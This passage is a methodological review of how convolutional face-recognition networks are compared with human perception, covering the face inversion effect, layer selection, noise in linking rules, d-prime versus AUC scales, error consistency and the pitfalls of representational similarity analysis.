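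Randomly chosen faces don't distinguish well between models, because pairs that differ in face shape usually differ in colour and texture too, and quite different models rank them in much the same order. Guo and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 by creating faces for which the models' predictions differed. They trained six versions of VGG-16, each with a different task or set of pictures. They used each version in turn as a stand-in for the human observer, and measured how much better a second copy of that version predicted its responses than the best of the other versions did. A program then adjusted the faces to increase this difference.

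Guo and colleagues tested 864 people on three kinds of face: computer-generated faces seen from the front, the same kind of face with the two heads in each pair turned 45 degrees apart, and photorealistic faces. Each person ranked sets of six pairs by how different the two faces looked. To avoid inflating the models' scores, the researchers chose each network's best layer using the rankings of all but one participant, then scored that layer against the remaining participant's rankings.

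The six networks did about equally well with randomly chosen frontal faces. Their scores differed more with the specially created faces, and every network scored well below the noise ceiling. Three networks did best across all conditions: one trained to identify real people, one trained to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting of computer-generated faces, and one trained only to classify objects.

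The layer that best matched human similarity judgements depended on the type of picture. It was in the middle of the networks for frontal faces, early in some networks and late in others for turned heads, and late for photorealistic faces in the two networks that did well on them. Guo and colleagues conclude that no single layer can correspond to the way people judge similarity, and that people may draw on both lower and higher levels. The late-intermediate peak in the video experiment therefore probably doesn't hold in general.

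### Getting the same faces wrong

Researchers can compare a model with people by checking whether they agree about similarity, or whether they make mistakes on the same faces. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial face-recognition systems in the summer of 2019. People averaged around 70% correct on four tests of judging whether two photographs show the same person. The best system made six errors in 700 pairs.

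Hancock and colleagues then altered photographs to change a person's apparent sex or race and paired each with an ordinary photograph of the same person. The best system accepted as matches all the men altered to look like women and 76% of the men altered to look Black. The systems that did best on the ordinary tests tended to accept the most altered faces. The researchers didn't show these altered pairs to people, but assumed that anyone would reject most of them at once. They point out that the systems aren't exactly wrong, since the underlying face is the same.

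People and systems found some of the same ordinary pairs difficult. The correlation between a system's confidence and people's accuracy on each pair averaged 0.41 when the photographs showed the same person and 0.27 when they didn't. The systems agreed more closely with one another, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.57. None of the faces were inverted, but comparing results pair by pair would suit inversion well. A network could lose the same 20 percentage points of accuracy as people but on quite different pairs, and an average would hide that difference.

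Strehle and colleagues tested for a more specific similarity, sensitivity to the spacing of features. Both of their networks responded more to changed spacing than to replaced features. But the spacing changes also altered the raw pixels more, which could explain the effect.

The researchers measured the differences within 192 pairs of altered faces, both in the pixels and in the second-to-last layer of each network. Relative to the pixels, the networks amplified differences in spacing but left differences in features about the same. The two networks' results across the pairs correlated at 0.92, despite their very different designs. Neither network has a separate channel for spacing, so learning to tell people apart is apparently enough to amplify spacing differences.

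Strehle and colleagues collected no human data, so we can't tell whether this result resembles human vision. An experimenter adjusted the spacing until the change was just noticeable, whereas the feature changes replaced a whole mouth or pair of eyes. People might well find the new features more obvious, which would be the opposite of the networks' order. The dispute about people was also over how much *inversion* reduces sensitivity to each kind of change, and this experiment used only upright faces.

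### The best match and the largest inversion effect

The table lists which of these experiments used inverted faces and which examined the layers of a model.

| Experiment | Inverted faces? | Model layers compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Freiwald and Tsao | Tilted heads, but no identity test | No |
| Taubert and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Yovel and Kanwisher | Yes | No |
| *Perceptual shape sensitivity to upright and inverted faces* | Yes | No |
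| Carlin and Kriegeskorte | No | Several models, not layers of one network |
| Jiahui and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Hancock and colleagues | No | No, only the systems' match scores |
| Strehle and colleagues | No | One layer of each network and the pixels |

No row has a plain "yes" in both columns. A layer's match to people's judgements of upright faces is not enough to fill this gap, because there are good reasons to think that the best-matching layer could be different from the one with the largest inversion effect.

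Judging how alike two faces look is a different task from recognising someone. In the video experiment, people judged similarity mostly by gender, age and ethnicity, which are probably still fairly easy to see in an upside-down face. Inversion mainly impairs the ability to tell individuals apart. A layer that sorts faces into broad groups could therefore match the similarity judgements better than a later layer that separates individuals, yet show a smaller inversion effect.

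Existing results are consistent with the inversion effect being largest in different layers from those that best match human judgements, but they don't establish it. Tian and colleagues found that VGG-Face represents upright and inverted faces very differently in its fully connected layers, and Guy and colleagues measured a large inversion effect in the last hidden layer of their networks. Layers at that depth matched people's arrangements of the video clips poorly. But nobody has measured the inversion effect in the late-intermediate layers of the same networks, where it might be just as large. For photorealistic faces, Guo and colleagues found the best match in late layers, so with those pictures the same layers could show both the largest inversion effect and the best match to human judgements.

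The object-trained network was among the three that best matched people's judgements in the 2026 experiment, yet the object-trained VGG-16 that Tian and colleagues tested showed no strict inversion effect. The two networks have the same design but were trained separately, so the newer one would need to be tested with inverted faces and objects to confirm that it behaves the same way. If it does, a network can agree with people about which upright faces look alike without showing the inversion effect.

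Guo and colleagues suggest that people draw on several levels at once. If so, the mismatch between layers is less puzzling, because no single layer would have to reproduce both results. Someone could judge resemblance mostly from the middle of the hierarchy and identity mostly from the top. The human inversion effect would then depend on how heavily people weight each level in each task.

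## How to compare a layer's inversion effect with human data

Researchers have measured the inversion effect in people and in model layers, but mostly with different faces, tasks and units. The eight steps below would make the results comparable. Most are standard practice in psychophysics, the measurement of how perception depends on the stimulus. Skipping even one can create a false inversion effect or hide a real one.

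### 1. Give the model and the people the same images and task

The model should see the same photographs as the people, cropped the same way and paired in the same trials. Human results borrowed from an older experiment were collected with different faces and often a different task. Gahl and colleagues, for instance, compared Yin's students, who had seen each stranger's face for three seconds, with networks that had learned to name 128 people. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* compares its networks' inversion effects with human ones, but the networks only had to decide whether a picture showed a face or an object, while the paper defines the human effect as a loss in recognising identity.

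One task that suits both people and models is to show two pairs of photographs and ask which pair shows the same person. The model picks the pair with the more similar feature vectors, so its expected accuracy is the AUC. The two photographs of the same person must differ, because a model without noise matches exact copies perfectly in either orientation. Each participant should see a given face in only one orientation, because seeing it upright may help them recognise it upside down soon afterwards.

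### 2. Test objects as well as faces

Measuring the strict effect requires testing both the model and people on a control task that calls for the same kind of judgement as the face task, such as telling individual cups or birds apart.

The model must also be able to do the task with upright objects. Otherwise, its performance has little room to fall when the objects are inverted. This floor effect may explain why the face-trained network of Yovel and colleagues did no worse on inverted birds than on upright ones. A single network trained on both faces and objects would be the closest match to a person.

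### 3. State the linking rule, including where the noise enters

The linking rule should specify how to compare two feature vectors, how the result becomes an answer, and whether noise enters in the image, the layer, the memory or the decision. In the distance example, the same decrease in distances could predict a loss of 32 points or no loss, depending on what happened to the noise.

Cottrell and Kapoor ran into this problem when their first memory model showed no inversion effect for unfamiliar faces. The model made few errors in either orientation, even though they could add noise both when it stored a face and when they showed it the face again.

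An invented example shows why more noise would not have helped. Suppose two faces lie 1.0 apart in the layer when upright and 0.9 apart when inverted. An observer stores one of them with noise of standard deviation σ, later sees both, and picks the closer match. The observer's chance of being right is Φ(distance / 2σ).

| Noise | Upright | Inverted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for both | 97.7% | 96.4% | 1.3 |
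| σ = 0.5 for both | 84.1% | 81.6% | 2.5 |
| σ = 0.25 upright, 0.5 inverted | 97.7% | 81.6% | 16.1 |

When the noise is equal in both orientations, the drop never goes much above 2.5 points, whatever the value of σ, because the layer separates inverted faces nearly as well as upright ones. The drop in the last row is large because the noise there depends on orientation.

The attractor layer that restored the effect probably works in a similar way. Because Cottrell and Kapoor trained it on upright faces, it should remove more noise from the memory of an upright face than from the memory of an inverted one.

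Cottrell and Kapoor conclude that a faithful model needs responses that change over time, as they do in an attractor network. Their result does not establish this, because any late stage that cleaned up upright faces more than inverted ones should also produce an inversion effect. They also added the attractor because the first version had failed, so they built the model to show the effect. A better test would be a result they did not design it to produce, such as the size of the loss for inverted houses or for faces turned by 90 degrees.

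To avoid this circularity, researchers can fit the noise σ to upright faces only. They adjust σ until the model's accuracy on upright faces equals people's, then use the same σ to predict its accuracy on inverted faces. If σ can differ between orientations, the model can match almost any human drop in accuracy.

### 4. Match upright performance, away from the floor and the ceiling

An observer who scores 99% on upright faces may lose a lot of information before any errors appear, while the accuracy of an observer who is close to guessing can't fall much further. Gahl and colleagues' ordinary network scored 4% on inverted faces, which leaves almost no room to show whether some inverted faces, or some angles, are harder than others.

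Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, advise aiming for about 75% correct and never more than 90%. For inversion, it makes sense to aim for an average of 75% across the two orientations. People usually lose about 20 points when faces are inverted, so if they scored 75% on upright faces in a two-choice test, they would score about 55% on inverted ones, barely above guessing. If they scored 85% on upright faces, they would score about 65% on inverted ones.

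Scores on upright images should be about equal for faces and objects, and for the model and the people. The safest way to match them is to choose harder or easier image pairs, then check the match on new participants. Riesenhuber and colleagues chose their pairs from a pilot experiment, but the next group still did almost ten points better on one kind of change than on the other.

### 5. Put the scores on one scale

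Even on the same task, whether faces or objects suffer more can depend on the scale. The AUC and d-prime measure the same overlap between same-person and different-person pairs. Suppose the similarities of both kinds of pair follow bell curves with the same spread, and d-prime is the distance between their averages in units of that spread. The difference between a random same-person score and a random different-person score then has an average of d-prime and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero. Therefore

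AUC = Φ(d′ / √2), or d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where z is the inverse of Φ: it converts a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. Here are two invented categories:

| | Upright AUC | Inverted AUC | Drop in AUC | Upright d′ | Inverted d′ | Drop in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 3.29 | 2.33 | 0.96 |
| Houses | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

Measured by AUC, the inversion effect is more than twice as large for houses as for faces, but measured by d-prime it is more than twice as large for faces. The results differ because AUC is compressed near its maximum of 1, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.95 for faces reflects a larger loss of signal than the drop from 0.75 to 0.65 for houses.

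The problem also affects real data. Yin's test had two choices, so his percentages convert in the same way. The converted figures are approximate because they come from his group averages.

| Material | Drop in points | Drop in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (photographs) | 28.8 | 1.55 |
| Houses | 9.9 | 0.46 |
| Aeroplanes | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| Faces (line drawings) | 14.9 | 0.72 |
| Period costumes | 3.3 | 0.36 |

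In percentage points, inversion hurt recognition of the line-drawn faces more than four times as much as recognition of the costumes. It hurt face recognition only twice as much in d-prime, because the costume scores were close to the ceiling.

His comparison of photographed faces with houses is safer because faces scored higher than houses when upright and lower when inverted. Any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher preserves this reversal. Matching the categories' upright performance gives the same protection, because the category that scores lower when inverted has then lost more on any such scale.

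Gahl and colleagues used the share of upright accuracy lost, which has a different problem in that it depends on the number of answer choices. An observer who falls from 90% correct to pure guessing loses 99% of their accuracy with 128 choices but only 44% with two.

Effect sizes such as Cohen's d have no units, but they can still be hard to compare. Cohen's d divides a difference by a standard deviation, and that standard deviation can measure different kinds of variation in different studies. Yovel and colleagues report a d of 5.94 for inverted faces in their face-trained network. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* quotes values of 0.24, 0.31 and 0.37 from an experiment with people. Compared directly, without checking what each standard deviation measures, these values would suggest that inversion hurts the network 16 to 25 times as much as it hurts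 people.

But the network's d depends on the spread between batches of 100 image pairs, all scored by one network. With four times as many pairs per batch, the spread would be about half as large and d would be nearly 12, although the network and its errors would be just the same. In a human experiment, the spread is usually between people, who differ in ability however many trials they do. (Even the formula for the network's d is unclear. The usual calculation for paired scores, dividing the published t of 43.02 by √30, gives 7.85.)

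For the face-or-object networks, the paper lists d values of 0.13 to 0.17 for the face inversion effects and calls them slightly smaller than the human ones. These numbers can't be Cohen's d, because for objects in one network the table gives a d of 0.20 next to a t of −0.004, which means practically no difference. The listed values match the standard deviations that the t tests imply. Recalculating from the t values gives effects on faces of about 0.39 to 0.53, slightly larger than the three human values. That comparison would not mean much either, because the spread in the networks is between images.

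It is better to report the drop itself, in d-prime and in raw accuracy, with a confidence interval that reflects variation across both participants and images. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes how to do this for similarity matrices by treating both as samples from larger populations, and the same principle applies to accuracy. To draw conclusions about a kind of network, researchers also need to train several copies.

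### 6. Choose the layer on separate data

If researchers test every layer and report the one that best matches the human data, some of the match will be luck. In a network with 16 layers, if the tests were independent and no layer had any real relationship to the human data, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one layer reached the usual 5% significance level. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

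One solution is to choose the layer with one set of data and score it on another. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a related method, nested cross-validation, when they predicted people's ratings of faces from networks in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior in understandable functional features*. An inner round of tests chooses the settings, and an outer round scores the result on trials that played no part in the choice. For an inversion study, both the people and the faces should be new in the final test. Otherwise the chosen layer may suit only the photographs used to choose it.

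The alternative is to report every layer and correct for the number of tests. This is more useful for finding where the inversion effect begins, because it shows whether the effect appears suddenly or builds up across layers. The comparison should also include the raw pixels, because in the experiment by Daube and colleagues, a simple statistical summary of the pixels predicted people's ratings almost as well as the best network.

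### 7. Compare the rotation curve and the individual errors

Testing at several angles, perhaps every 30 degrees from upright to inverted, gives seven points to match instead of two. This can expose mismatches, such as people's performance declining steadily while the ISL's drops early. The researcher should use the same linking rule at every angle and keep the noise value set with upright faces.

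Errors on individual trials are a harder test. The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It asks whether two observers get the same images right and wrong more often than they would by chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of trials on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model each get 75% right. By chance, both would be right on 56.25% of trials and both wrong on 6.25%, so p_exp is 0.625. If they agree on 80% of trials, κ is 0.175 / 0.375, or about 0.47. Klein and colleagues proved that when accuracies are equal, κ can be read as a rate of copying. In this example, κ would be 0.47 if the model copied the person's result on 47% of trials and responded independently on the rest.

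In one example from *Beyond accuracy*, people and networks classified 160 line drawings. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not make more human-like errors, which an average score would not have shown.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go. If the person gets 75% right and the model 95%, they must disagree on at least 20% of trials, and κ cannot exceed about 0.27. If the model makes no errors, κ is zero whatever the person does. This is another reason to match performance first. Klein and colleagues recommend that people ideally get half the trials right, because κ then equals the copying rate for a model of any accuracy. In a two-choice test, however, getting half right is no better than guessing, so following this recommendation would require a task with more possible answers.

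Pooling upright and inverted trials can also inflate κ. Suppose two observers each score 95% on upright faces and 65% on inverted ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Across all trials, κ is 0.14, only because both observers do worse on inverted faces. When κ is calculated separately for each orientation, it is zero.

κ also needs a lot of data. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known comparison of 52 networks. They recalculated that comparison with confidence intervals. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, but no network's interval was separate from its neighbours'. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models, any of the top ten except the leader could have been the second best. Error consistency can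 therefore show that networks make different mistakes from people, but it can seldom show which network comes closest.

The recommended minimum for estimating κ is 1,000 trials per observer. An inversion study that calculates κ separately for upright faces, inverted faces, upright objects and inverted objects would need about 4,000 trials per observer, which would take several sessions.

The choice of images matters as much as their number. If most pairs are either obvious or impossible, almost any two observers will agree on them. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) is named after this problem, and it also warns against comparing κ with the correlations from RSA. Both range from −1 to 1, but a κ of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.4 do not mean the same degree of agreement.

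### 8. Use human reliability as the limit

The noise ceiling for an inversion effect may be low. Scores averaged over many people may be quite reliable, but the effect is the difference between two scores, so it is noisier than either one.

Imagine that people's upright and inverted scores vary equally, that each has a reliability of 0.8 (the correlation between two halves of the test), and that the two scores correlate at 0.6. The reliability of the difference is

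(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

If the measured inversion effects have a reliability of 0.5, even a model that perfectly predicted how much inversion impairs each person would correlate with them at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The strict inversion effect also subtracts the inversion effect for objects, so it will often be even less reliable. The effect of inversion on a pair of images is also harder to measure than the pair's difficulty.

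Researchers often take the agreement between people as the limit. Brain-Score, for example, divides a model's κ by the κ between people. This limit is reasonable for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone, but a model fitted to one person can exceed it. In an experiment by Daube and colleagues, fourteen people each completed 1,800 trials for each of four colleagues they knew. On each trial they saw six computer-generated faces, chose the one most like the colleague, and rated the resemblance. Models fitted to a participant predicted that person's ratings better than other participants' ratings did, because people judged in consistent but individual ways. For a fitted model, the limit is how well the person's own answers agree when they repeat the same trials.

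### Similarity that comes from the wrong features

RSA is a popular addition to accuracy tests because it uses every pair of images, but a high score does not show that two systems respond to the same features. To demonstrate this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained VGG-16 networks on photographs from ten categories, adding to each photograph a single pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks came to rely on the pixel completely, classifying photographs perfectly with it and close to chance without it.

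The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that an ordinary network treated as similar. On pictures with the pixels, the cheating networks' similarity matrices matched the ordinary network's about as well as those of two ordinary networks match each other. The match was much poorer when the pixel positions did not follow this pattern.

Real brain data gave the same kind of result. Networks that relied on a small white patch matched recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex as well as networks trained on natural photographs did. For human brain scans, it was enough to place the pixels by an obvious hierarchy, with living things apart from objects and faces apart from bodies, without copying the brain's similarity matrix.

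These clues were artificial, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similar clues explain the published matches between networks and brains. They call their results "not an indictment of RSA per se". But real faces also differ in many simple ways that could produce a misleading match. For example, a layer that encoded little more than skin tone and hair length might partly match how people arranged the video clips in Jiahui and colleagues' experiment.

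Turning a photograph upside down leaves its colours and overall brightness unchanged, so if inverting faces changes people's judgements and a layer's similarity matrix in the same way, overall colour and brightness can't be the reason. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled experiments of this kind, along with more varied sets of images and methods besides RSA. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later version of their argument, points out that networks with high RSA scores fail to account for most psychology experiments on vision.

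Defenders of RSA reply that it is useful to ignore which neurons carry information, because two brain areas can carry the same information in different neurons, and a later area that reads it out may not be affected by the difference. Dujmović and colleagues accept this, but object that RSA also ignores which features of the image the neurons respond to, which most researchers want to know. Statistics that treat the images as a random sample show whether a match should hold for other images of the same kind, but they won't reveal a confound that all the images share.

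Other work has found that RSA can also make similar systems look different. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network's responses may reflect some features much more strongly than others, and these then dominate the comparison. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA leaves open whether a network works the way the brain does, partly because researchers can choose among different similarity measures.

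*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. In these networks, many different sets of connections can compute the same function. Unless a constraint determines the similarity matrix, the matrix can drift while the function stays the same, and RSA scores change with it. Different constraints can also lead to different matrices, even when each constraint allows only one. Face networks are not linear, so the analysis doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that a low RSA score need not mean a different computation.

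*Contravariance Theory* (2026) also proposes a remedy. It splits a similarity matrix into a core that the task requires and a remainder that it does not, then removes the remainder, which can be large enough to make two networks with the same function look unrelated. This makes RSA agree with regression, the other common way of comparing networks with brains. The argument applies to networks that perform well on hard tasks, so it suits face identification better than coarse sorting. In a study of inversion, researchers could remove whatever a layer does not need for identifying people and then test whether inverting the faces changes what is left.

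Daube and colleagues took a more direct approach. They generated faces with a program that had separate settings for three-dimensional shape and surface texture, so they could check which settings influenced people's ratings and which influenced each network's predictions. Shape predicted people's ratings, but texture did not. The networks that best predicted these ratings were also the ones whose predictions depended on the same aspects of shape as people's did, on the same trials. Using this method with upright and inverted faces could show whether inversion makes people and a layer less sensitive to the same features.
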